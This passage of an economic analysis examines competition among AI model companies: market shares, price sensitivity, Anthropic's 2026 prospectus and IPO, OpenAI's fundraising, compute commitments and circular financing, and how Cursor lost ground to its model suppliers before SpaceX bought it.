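Market-share figures for AI models come mostly from companies with a stake in the result, and they measure different things. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that is a large investor in Anthropic, publishes the best-known series on business spending, based on surveys of corporate buyers and its own estimates. Its *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) gave these shares of what businesses spend on access to language models:

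| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Anthropic did even better in coding, with an estimated 54% of spending to OpenAI's 21%. Menlo has an interest in these results, but independent evidence from Epoch AI also shows Anthropic's revenue growing faster. After each company reached $1 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold, though Anthropic's growth had slowed to about sevenfold since July 2025. Anthropic gained those customers with less money and less compute than OpenAI, though it had enough money to stay close to the frontier.

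Consumers have moved more slowly. Similarweb, which sells web traffic data, estimated that ChatGPT received about 87% of visits to AI chatbot sites at the start of 2025 and about 65% a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to about 21%. These figures leave out phone apps and the AI answers in Google's search engine, so they probably understate Google's reach. ChatGPT lost share mainly to Google, which could promote Gemini through products billions of people already used. OpenAI still served about a billion people in 2026.

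*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed independent evidence. It combines daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, with records of how companies used models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four economists worked at Microsoft and one was affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and startups, and almost half of its recent traffic was programming, so market shares on OpenRouter do not describe the whole market.

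On OpenRouter, the leading company changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic had 50% of tokens early in the year, Google had just over 40% by the middle, and xAI took a large share from both in late August with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model. None of the ten most popular models in December, which handled about 60% of tokens, had existed in February. Yet the largest company's share stayed between 25% and 50% all year, whichever company it was. Token share also differs from share of spending. Menlo put Anthropic far ahead in coding spending in late 2025, while xAI led OpenRouter's programming category, because a cheap model can process many tokens for little money.

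Demirer and colleagues then studied the effects of new model releases. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost exactly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rivals' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. It took little use from other models and appeared to attract new use. A better model thus often helped a company keep its existing customers, a smaller effect than one would expect from Casado's second claim.

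Most businesses in the Azure data stuck to one model at a time. The share using several in the same month grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these companies sent more than 90% of their use to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpreted their use of other models as experiments. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models then, so the data provide little evidence about switching between companies. A buyer that concentrates its use on one supplier may be loyal or ready to move everything at once. Menlo's surveys suggest some loyalty, since only 11% of business teams said in mid-2025 that they had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier.

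Customers also did not always want the best model. They used the most capable models for programming and much weaker ones for translation and trivia. In December 2025, nine tenths of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored below about 0.6 on an index where the best model scored more than 0.7. Companies can therefore compete for much of the market without reaching the frontier.

#### Price cuts

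Flywheel investors expect subsidies to produce growth, so how much customers respond to price matters too. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, and tracked how customers responded as those prices changed from day to day. Comparing expensive models with cheap ones would not have isolated the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

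A host that cut its price by 10% sold about 12% more tokens, so its revenue barely changed while it paid for more compute. The whole market must respond less than this, because some of those extra tokens came from other hosts. OpenRouter also sends many requests to cheap hosts automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. The estimate covers only the first few days after a price change, and demand may grow more over a year or two as companies build new products around cheaper models. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that a model company can achieve lasting growth by cutting prices.

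### Natural monopoly or commodity?

Economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have made the main academic case that the market will concentrate. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. They reasoned that the fixed cost of training favors the company with the most customers, and that because one model can serve many industries, a company entering a new market can reuse what it has already paid for. They updated the argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), after several rivals had caught up with OpenAI. They described competition as fierce but expected rising costs for compute, data and talent to push the industry toward concentration, and warned that the market might tip to one company.

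Scale gives the leader an advantage only if it has more customers than its rivals or if they cannot raise enough money to cover the same fixed costs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all afford to train frontier models, so they share the market and each pays for much the same research. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies making closed models on OpenRouter stayed at 10 from April to December 2025, while the number making open-weight models grew to 75. High fixed costs seem to limit how many companies can stay near the frontier, but they have not yet reduced the number to one.

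Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that the industry also concentrates because most people use a single chatbot for everything, so even an excellent specialized model struggles to find users. They propose software that sends each request to the most suitable model. Several of them work for Martian, which sells such software.

Grogan argued in March 2026 that open-weight models had already matched commercial ones for most tasks, so large-scale training no longer protected a company, and the value would move to businesses that build applications. If models were interchangeable, competition should push the price of similar models toward the cost of running them. Demirer and colleagues found this only among open-weight models, where more than 20 hosts sometimes sell the same model. Closed models cost about eight times as much as open ones with similar benchmark scores,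 and their prices rarely changed after launch. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens nevertheless fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. Customers must value something the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, privacy, support or a familiar brand.

Capability that was at the frontier a year ago is now close to a commodity, while the newest capability still sells at a premium for some months. A model company earns that premium by continuing to spend, as Casado feared, but a company with less money can earn it too. In Menlo's figures, concentration among the three largest suppliers barely changed between 2023 and 2025 (their squared shares add up to 2,693 points in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025), yet OpenAI's share nearly halved and Anthropic took first place.

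## Does growth bring in a larger next round?

Casado's third claim, that growth brings a larger next round, held for Anthropic but not for OpenAI in the fall of 2026. The two largest model companies both sought money from investors after months of fast growth. Anthropic raised more in its initial public offering than in any earlier round. OpenAI sought about a quarter of what it had raised in March, and by early December it still hadn't raised the full amount.

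### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's full accounts first became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), the company's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss, the amount by which running and research costs exceeded revenue, shrank from $2.1 billion to $693 million. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. A company can lose money and still gain cash because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash.

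Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses on record. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, the notes do too, and the company has to record the rise as a loss. Suppose a lender's $10 billion note converts into 1% of a company worth $1 trillion. If the company's value doubles, the note is worth $20 billion, and the company reports a $10 billion loss without paying out any money. This kind of loss therefore grows as investors value Anthropic more highly. A similar charge of about $34 billion made up most of the company's $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

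Anthropic added its third-quarter results on 2 November, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists them alongside the second quarter's. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | –1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | +1.0 |
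| Third | 17.0 | –0.6 |

Revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second but only 47% from the second to the third. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, thought the third quarter was disappointing and attributed this partly to a period when rivals' models were better in practice (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, 2026). The operating result turned negative for two main reasons. Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and it recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without the donation charges, its operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion.

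### The money Anthropic has kept

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If so, the company has spent only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding in 2021.

The operating losses roughly support his claim. They were $3 billion in 2024, $8.1 billion in 2025 and $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $12 billion in all, and part of that was pay in shares. Customers paid Anthropic about $38 billion over 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, so they have financed far more of its work than its shareholders have.

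Investors' money did matter earlier. PitchBook's totals imply that Anthropic had raised about $29 billion by the end of 2025, and by Dina's account it had $20.3 billion left in cash and short-term investments. It had spent roughly $8 billion to reach annual revenue of $4.6 billion and to develop the models that sold well in 2026. But the $95.6 billion it raised in the first half of 2026 cannot have paid for that half-year's growth, because its operations were bringing in more cash than they used.

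Until the end of 2025, Anthropic followed the cycle that Wang described, in which money comes before growth. Then it raised more than ten times what it had spent by then and set most of the money aside. It may have done so because investors were willing at the time and might not be later. A reserve also protects a company in the kind of price war that Telser analyzed. A more specific reason may be Anthropic's contracts for compute.

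### How compute commitments work

By 10 November, Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. The yearly averages follow from the payment deadlines in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
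| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Most of these contracts bind Anthropic whether or not it needs the compute. A September draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of spending with six partners. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or had to pay it regardless of usage, Dina reported. Anthropic wrote of its contract with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A company that has promised to buy $10 billion of compute in a year but needs only $6 billion still pays $10 billion, so each unit it uses costs two thirds more than planned.

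In that draft, Anthropic owed $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years. Equipment leases tied to the chip designer Broadcom added $161.2 billion. Anthropic's agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, were easier to exit. By November the Google contract had grown to about $121.3 billion.

Suppliers want such promises because they have to build before they can sell. Broadcom, for example, sought $60 billion in loans to pay for its chips. Lenders who expect to be repaid out of Anthropic's rent have to believe that Anthropic will still be paying in 2030. A customer with $4.6 billion in yearly revenue could hardly have convinced them by itself, but one with $131 billion in the bank can. So the unspent money probably helps Anthropic by letting it reserve compute that it will pay for later, mostly out of revenue. If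 Anthropic used the money to pay the bills directly, it would last only about a year and a half.

Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay. He said Anthropic planned for a case near the 10th percentile, so it expected growth to beat the plan about nine times out of ten. The $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 resulted from that caution. A company with more money could afford to plan for a higher percentile, and would then pay less for compute whenever growth was strong. This is an advantage of capital, though a smaller one than Casado had in mind.

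Customers have promised Anthropic much less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses paying for what they used, many under contracts that let them cut back or leave at short notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year contracts.

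OpenAI is in a similar position. The Information reported in July that it had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centers (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic's was $68 billion for the third quarter. Each company has promised suppliers about 13 times its annualized revenue.

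### Three times more?

The table shows how the 2026 rounds compare with Casado's tripling.

| Company and round | Amount | Multiple of the round before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first quarter | $30 billion | – |
| Anthropic, second quarter | $65 billion | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, November | $119.5 billion | 1.8 |
| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | – |
| OpenAI, fall, lowered target | $20 billion | 0.16 |
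| OpenAI, fall, secured by early December | $11 billion | 0.09 |

The November figure for Anthropic, $119.5 billion, combines a public offering and a $26 billion private sale. The company first offered the public about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, the largest public offering on record. The final number was 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Existing shareholders also planned to sell in the offering and keep the proceeds, so Anthropic received less than the full $119.5 billion.

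Without the $15 billion that investors had promised before the second-quarter round, the multiples are 1.7 and 2.4, still less than a tripling. OpenAI's March round came closest to what Casado describes, since it was about twice as large as everything the company had raised before.

#### Anthropic's shares

Investors had expected Anthropic to be worth about $2 trillion when it listed, but it sold its shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation after enthusiasm for AI companies had cooled for a month. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

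The following week the shares fell to $73.85, below the offer price, then recovered to $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). They closed at $119.68 on 3 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

Anthropic and its shareholders sold about 8% of the company for $119.5 billion. The same 8% would have brought in $106 billion at the late-November low and $172 billion at the 3 December price. Depending on the week, the company's valuation would have been 1.6 to 2.7 times that of the previous round, though its revenue cannot have changed much in those two weeks.

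#### OpenAI's round

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and OpenAI lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to a Financial Times report of 1 December summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters put the valuation first sought at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in early November and has given investors more time to commit the rest. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

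OpenAI was growing during this time. It told the newspaper that its run-rate revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that the portion from businesses had doubled. (Deutscher gives 77% as the growth over a whole year, a much slower rate.) OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. If growth alone determined the size of the next round, investors should have been eager.

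Investors worried about what the growth cost. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. Its run-rate revenue was $50 billion by the end of the quarter, so if sales rose throughout, its revenue for those three months was at most about $12.5 billion. That means it lost more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about three cents. The Financial Times pointed out that OpenAI's loss in that quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

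Investors also had reason to distrust the figures. In September, OpenAI told them that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month before. A company that raises money based on its annualized revenue is hurt when investors stop believing that figure.

Anthropic's success may have made things harder for OpenAI. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Investors who want a stake in a leading model company can now buy one on the stock market and sell it the next day, and they can compare OpenAI's price with Anthropic's. OpenAI's losses were not the only cause of its difficulties, because a general fall in AI shares and the prospect of stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections hurt both companies.

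These figures give a rough estimate of the exponent a from the earlier model, which measures how strongly investors favor the leader. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about 1.36 times OpenAI's. At the offer price, its valuation was 1.2 times OpenAI's, so a was about 0.6, too low for the leader's advantage to compound. Two weeks later, at the price of 3 December, its valuation was about 1.7 times OpenAI's and a was about 1.8, which means investors favored the leader heavily. The estimate is rough because OpenAI's shares do not trade daily and few buyers had accepted $1.25 trillion. It still suggests that one year's funding ratio is a poor basis for projecting several rounds ahead.

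### Suppliers that are also investors

Part of the money in these rounds comes from companies that sell compute to the model companies. Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others invested in OpenAI's March round, and Microsoft had invested in at least four rounds by then. Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies were to buy shares in Anthropic's $26 billion private sale, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026). Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by what it calls strategic business partners.

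Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through their online marketplaces. All three also compete with it for users.

Money invested in an AI company can return to the investor as sales. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a model company, which spends it all on computing from the cloud company. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales and, if the computing cost $6 billion to provide, a $4 billion profit. But no outsider has paid anything. The cloud company has in effect exchanged computing that cost it $6 billion for shares, and whether it made a profit depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

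When a chip maker invests in a model company, its money may return indirectly. The model company rents computing power from a cloud company, which buys the chip maker's chips.

Critics worry that such sales look like demand. Investors in the cloud company see its revenue rising and pay for more data centers, which then need customers. A rise in the AI company's valuation adds to the effect. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon recorded a gain of $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and had $15 billion left to provide under a financing agreement. Such gains raise Amazon's reported profit for as long as investors are optimistic about Anthropic, even if Anthropic buys nothing from Amazon.

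Defenders reply, as Casado did, that the chips are in use. Anthropic's third quarter supports them, since it paid a premium for $5 billion of compute at short notice, which a company would not do if there were plenty to spare. But chips can be in use without any customer paying for the work. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, so four fifths of its compute spending went to developing models that it hoped to sell later.

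A better test is whether customers' payments cover the compute bill. In the first half, Anthropic's customers paid $16.3 billion and all its compute cost about $12.1 billion, so it could have paid for the compute without money from suppliers. The $26 billion that suppliers and other technology companies agreed to invest in November would cover a little over four months of the payments due in the next year. OpenAI fails the test, because investors paid for more than half of its third-quarter costs. The Information reported in December that OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. The worry about circular financing therefore applies much more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

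Even Anthropic's revenue may depend indirectly on investors. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If some of them are application companies funded by venture capital, then part of Anthropic's revenue comes from venture capitalists. If investors lost interest in AI, that money would run out at the same time as Anthropic's own funding.

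### Profit on one model, loss on the next

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 allow a rough check of Casado's main concern, that model companies profit on each model only until they pay for the next. The left column deducts all of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending from the half-year's revenue, as a stand-in for the cost of developing the models it was selling. The right column instead deducts spending on research compute in the same half-year, most of it for future models. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

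| | Past development | Current development |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Compute for serving customers | –2.4 | –2.4 |
| Staff and all other costs | –4.9 | –4.9 |
| Compute for development | –7.3 | –9.7 |
| Result | +1.7 | –0.7 |

By this calculation, Anthropic made $1.7 billion on its existing models and lost $0.7 billion after paying for their successors. The actual profit on the existing models is probably higher, because the 2025 figure includes the cost of serving that year's customers and the models kept selling after June. Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The first-half figures give only $1.35, so the company must be using a different period or a narrower definition.

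How much outside money the cycle needs depends on how fast revenue and model costs grow. In Casado's hypothetical case, the company earns $2 billion from its first model and needs $3 billion to build the next, so it is $1 billion short. If the pattern continues, the second model brings in $6 billion, the third costs $9 billion, and the shortfall is $3 billion. The next shortfall is $9 billion. Investors have to triple their contribution each time just to keep the company at the frontier, and none of that money is left to outspend the companies that build on its models.

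A company needs outside money only when its next model costs more than its current one brings in. If each model brings in four times its cost and the next costs three times as much, the company can pay for the next model and have money left over. Anthropic has come close to funding itself in 2026, because its revenue grew about twelvefold in a year while its compute spending grew about fourfold. If customers instead of investors paid for a company's growth, its lead would be more durable than anything in Casado's February argument, because it wouldn't depend on raising another round. But Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and it has warned that losses will continue.

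### What would stop the cycle

A company can keep going through a moderate shortage of money. If investors gave Casado's hypothetical company $2 billion instead of $3 billion after its second model, it would spend $8 billion on the third instead of $9 billion. By the rough estimate in the previous section, that would set it back about two weeks. Spending commitments take away this flexibility. A company that has already signed for $9 billion of compute has to find the last $1 billion, and it defaults if nobody lends it the money.

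By Anthropic's own figures, if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, customers would pay about $288 billion, against $452 billion in commitments over the same period. The gap of about $163 billion is larger than the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted. With the November money, Anthropic could probably cover it, though salaries and other costs would use up much of what remained. If revenue fell by half, the gap would be about $308 billion, more than the reserve and the whole November sale combined. Anthropic could cancel some contracts, so these gaps are upper limits. It can survive several years without growth, but a large and lasting fall in revenue would leave it unable to pay.

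Several things could cause such a fall. Prices for a given level of capability drop quickly, and customers who pay by use can leave within weeks. Anthropic has estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it would lose that income by enforcing them. Models might also stop improving predictably, and Wang named predictable improvement as a condition for the whole cycle. In that case a company could save money by training less, but low-cost competitors would catch up with it, and it would still have to pay for the compute.

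Shareholders would lose first, including those who bought in November. The early investors who sold in the offering have already taken their money, as venture capitalists did at Uber and WeWork. Suppliers would lose next, and those that own shares in their customer would lose on both the unpaid contract and the shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other profits to absorb this, but smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda, and lenders who have financed chips for one customer, are more exposed. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) said buyers should expect a discount on Anthropic's shares because of the risk from its dependence on suppliers after 2029.

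The data centers would still exist, and their owners would rent them to someone else, probably for less. Cheaper compute would help smaller developers and application companies, so a collapse at one model company could leave the industry less concentrated.

The losses would also reach people who never chose to invest in AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October that the offering could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. According to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, and funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares at any price.

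## Are model companies taking the markets of the companies built on them?

Casado's last claim is that a company with enough money takes the markets of everyone who builds on its models. Coding tools are the best test of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied models to Cursor and then sold their own coding products. Anthropic's product overtook Cursor in revenue in less than a year. But Cursor kept growing, and in August 2026 it became part of SpaceX, whose models trailed those of both suppliers.

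### How a supplier can squeeze its customers

A supplier doesn't have to read its API customers' requests to gain the knowledge of their business that Casado described on Latent Space. If one coding company's bill doubles every few months, the supplier can tell that programmers will pay for such a tool. It learns less about what makes the tool good, because only the application company sees which suggestions programmers accept or reject. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* gives records of these choices as an example of what helps a company adapt a model to its product.

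The supplier also sets its rival's main cost. Casado supposed that an API business keeps 60% to 80% of its revenue after paying to run the model. If a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding tool but makes requests that cost $30 at API prices, a supplier that keeps 70% spends $9 to serve those requests.

| Monthly result | Programmer uses an application company's tool | Programmer uses the supplier's own tool |
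|---|---|---|
| Programmer pays | $20 | $20 |
| Application company | loses $10 | – |
| Supplier | earns $21 | earns $11 |

The application company loses money on a customer who would be profitable for the supplier. If each charges the customer $20, the application company breaks even when the customer's requests cost $20 at API prices, while the supplier breaks even at $67. The supplier can therefore offer more than three times as much usage without subsidizing its product.

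But the supplier earns $10 less when it wins this customer than when it leaves her with the application company, whose investors are covering the difference. It gains by taking her only if those investors would soon stop paying, or if the application company might send her requests to another supplier's model. A chip shortage gives the supplier even less reason to take her, because it could sell the capacity its discounted subscribers use to someone else at full price.

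A supplier can also hold back its newest model, or share less of the information and tools that customers use to adapt a model. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a developer sometimes shares less because the same information and tools would also make a competing model easier to adopt.

### Cursor's suppliers become its rivals

Four students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere, Cursor's maker, in 2022. They improved on Microsoft's open-source code editor, VS Code, and released Cursor in March 2023. Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?* gives Anysphere's run-rate revenue and valuation over the next three years. The last column divides valuation by revenue.

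| Date | Run-rate revenue | Valuation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | $100 million | $2.5 billion | 25 |
| June 2025 | $500 million | $9.9 billion | 20 |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $29.3 billion | 29 |
| June 2026 | about $4 billion | $60 billion | 15 |

Cursor got the models behind this growth largely from Anthropic. In *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a profile on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 relays an employee's statement that Cursor once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That is hard to believe of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year was $1.2 billion, so 40% would have been $480 million, while Cursor probably took in less than $150 million. Cursor lost money on its customers, but it can hardly have spent more than three times its revenue on one supplier. The share may have been that high briefly at an earlier point,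 when both companies were small.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. According to 鲍, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major commercial product. Claude Code worked in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and carried out whole tasks instead of suggesting lines of code in an editor. OpenAI sold a similar product, Codex.

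Cursor soon passed the cost of models on to its customers. In June 2025 it replaced the fixed allowance of requests in its $20 subscription with $20 of model use at API prices. That bought roughly 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, or 9 cents each, according to Simplify, a job-search site that profiles employers. Some users ran out after a few requests and faced unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologized and offered refunds.

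In November 2025 Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* credits it with moving programmers from getting help inside an editor to using agents that do the whole job, and says Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025. By February 2026 Claude Code had a revenue run-rate of $2.5 billion and Cursor about $2 billion. Codex had reached $1 billion in January. At those rates, Claude Code had 45% of the three products' combined revenue, Cursor 36% and Codex 18%. Their shares of the whole market were lower, because it also includes other coding tools such as Microsoft's GitHub Copilot.

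These shares also understate what the model companies collected, since Cursor passed much of its revenue on to them. According to Simplify's summary of a September 2026 Wired article, Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of the year, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from it. Cursor depended on its suppliers far more than OpenAI depended on Cursor, since that amount is about a quarter of Cursor's run-rate in June but only 2% of OpenAI's in September.

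### Windsurf in 2025

In the spring of 2025 Windsurf, a smaller coding tool, was negotiating a sale to OpenAI for about $3 billion. Anthropic did not want to supply its closest competitor, so it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. The OpenAI purchase lapsed in July, and Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and leading researchers, a type of deal that usually escapes ordinary merger review. Within days Cognition, the maker of Devin, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and most of the staff.

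Windsurf survived under another application company, and not all of its users moved to Claude Code or Codex. Google took only the people and a license, which suggests that it valued the team more than the customers. But Anthropic had shown that it could cut an application company's supply of models at a few days' notice, and 鲍 reports that Cursor's leaders feared for their own supply.

### Cursor builds a model

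On 5 January 2026 Truell told all staff at a meeting that Cursor had to develop its own models, and asked them to cancel all nonessential meetings. Cursor built its Composer series by training Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi further on programming. It said that more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own.

Casado, whose firm had invested in Cursor, said in February that Cursor had built a nearly state-of-the-art model for at most a hundredth of the usual cost, and that the model was for a time the world's most popular for coding. His cost comparison excludes what the developer of the underlying model spent.

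Even so, the approach improved Cursor's finances, because Cursor pays no supplier's margin on requests that go to Composer. In the earlier example, if Cursor could serve the $30 of requests for the same $9 that the supplier spends, its $10 loss would become an $11 profit. Komo reports that Cursor reached a slight gross profit in 2026, meaning that customers finally paid a little more than it cost to serve them. Gross profit is calculated before subtracting research and salaries, and training a competitive model takes many more chips than renting one.

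### The sale to SpaceX

In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it didn't buy the company, it would pay $10 billion, which PitchBook (2026) describes as the price of a joint effort to train models. SpaceX was interested in programming, where xAI's Grok models were behind. In June, days after its stock market listing, it signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor entirely with shares, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*. The sale closed on 14 August.

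Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime, including its upcoming Astra. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

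By OpenAI's account, it was not trying to win Cursor's users, but a supplier that wanted to weaken a rival could have used the same clause the same way. The clause also makes it harder for application companies to sell themselves to a model company, since they can lose their other suppliers if they do.

The cutoff never took full effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family and that OpenAI obtained stronger protections on how others use its models' output. These protections suggest that OpenAI's main worry was distillation. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026) adds that OpenAI will make Astra available to more developers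 and businesses.

By then SpaceX had rebranded Cursor as Grok Build, a name it also uses for its own terminal tool. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) notes that Cursor's agent harness, the software that directs a model through a task, now runs the terminal tool, so SpaceX has replaced part of its own product with technology it bought.

### Conquered or bought?

Parts of this story fit Casado's argument. A supplier saw a customer succeed, entered the customer's market with a product that cost the supplier less to run, and passed the customer within a year. Cursor then decided it could not keep up without far more compute than it could pay for, and gave up its independence to get it. Investors also came to value Cursor's revenue less. SpaceX paid 15 times Cursor's run-rate, about half the multiple of November 2025. In the fall of 2026, the valuation OpenAI sought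 and Anthropic's offer price were 22 to 25 times those companies' run-rates.

The claim that the richer company "necessarily" takes its customers' share fits less well. Cursor's run-rate doubled from $2 billion to $4 billion in the four months after February 2026, when Claude Code was already ahead. Cursor lost share, but the market was growing fast enough for both products to grow. Its buyer was a model company that had fallen behind and wanted Cursor's users and data, not one of the suppliers that had squeezed it. PitchBook counted the deal as a further sign that xAI was absorbing enormous sums with no clear path to catching the leaders. In Casado's account, money produces a model and the model attracts users, but SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares for Cursor because its own models had not attracted those users.

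Growth may have slowed after the sale. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), citing SpaceX's filings, reports that Cursor contributed $608 million in revenue from 14 August to the end of September. That is an annual rate of about $4.6 billion, only about 15% above the June figure. Some investors had expected more than $7 billion by the end of the year. The June figure and the later rate may not be comparable, since a run-rate can include sales that accountants record later. OpenAI's notice in August may also have put some customers off.

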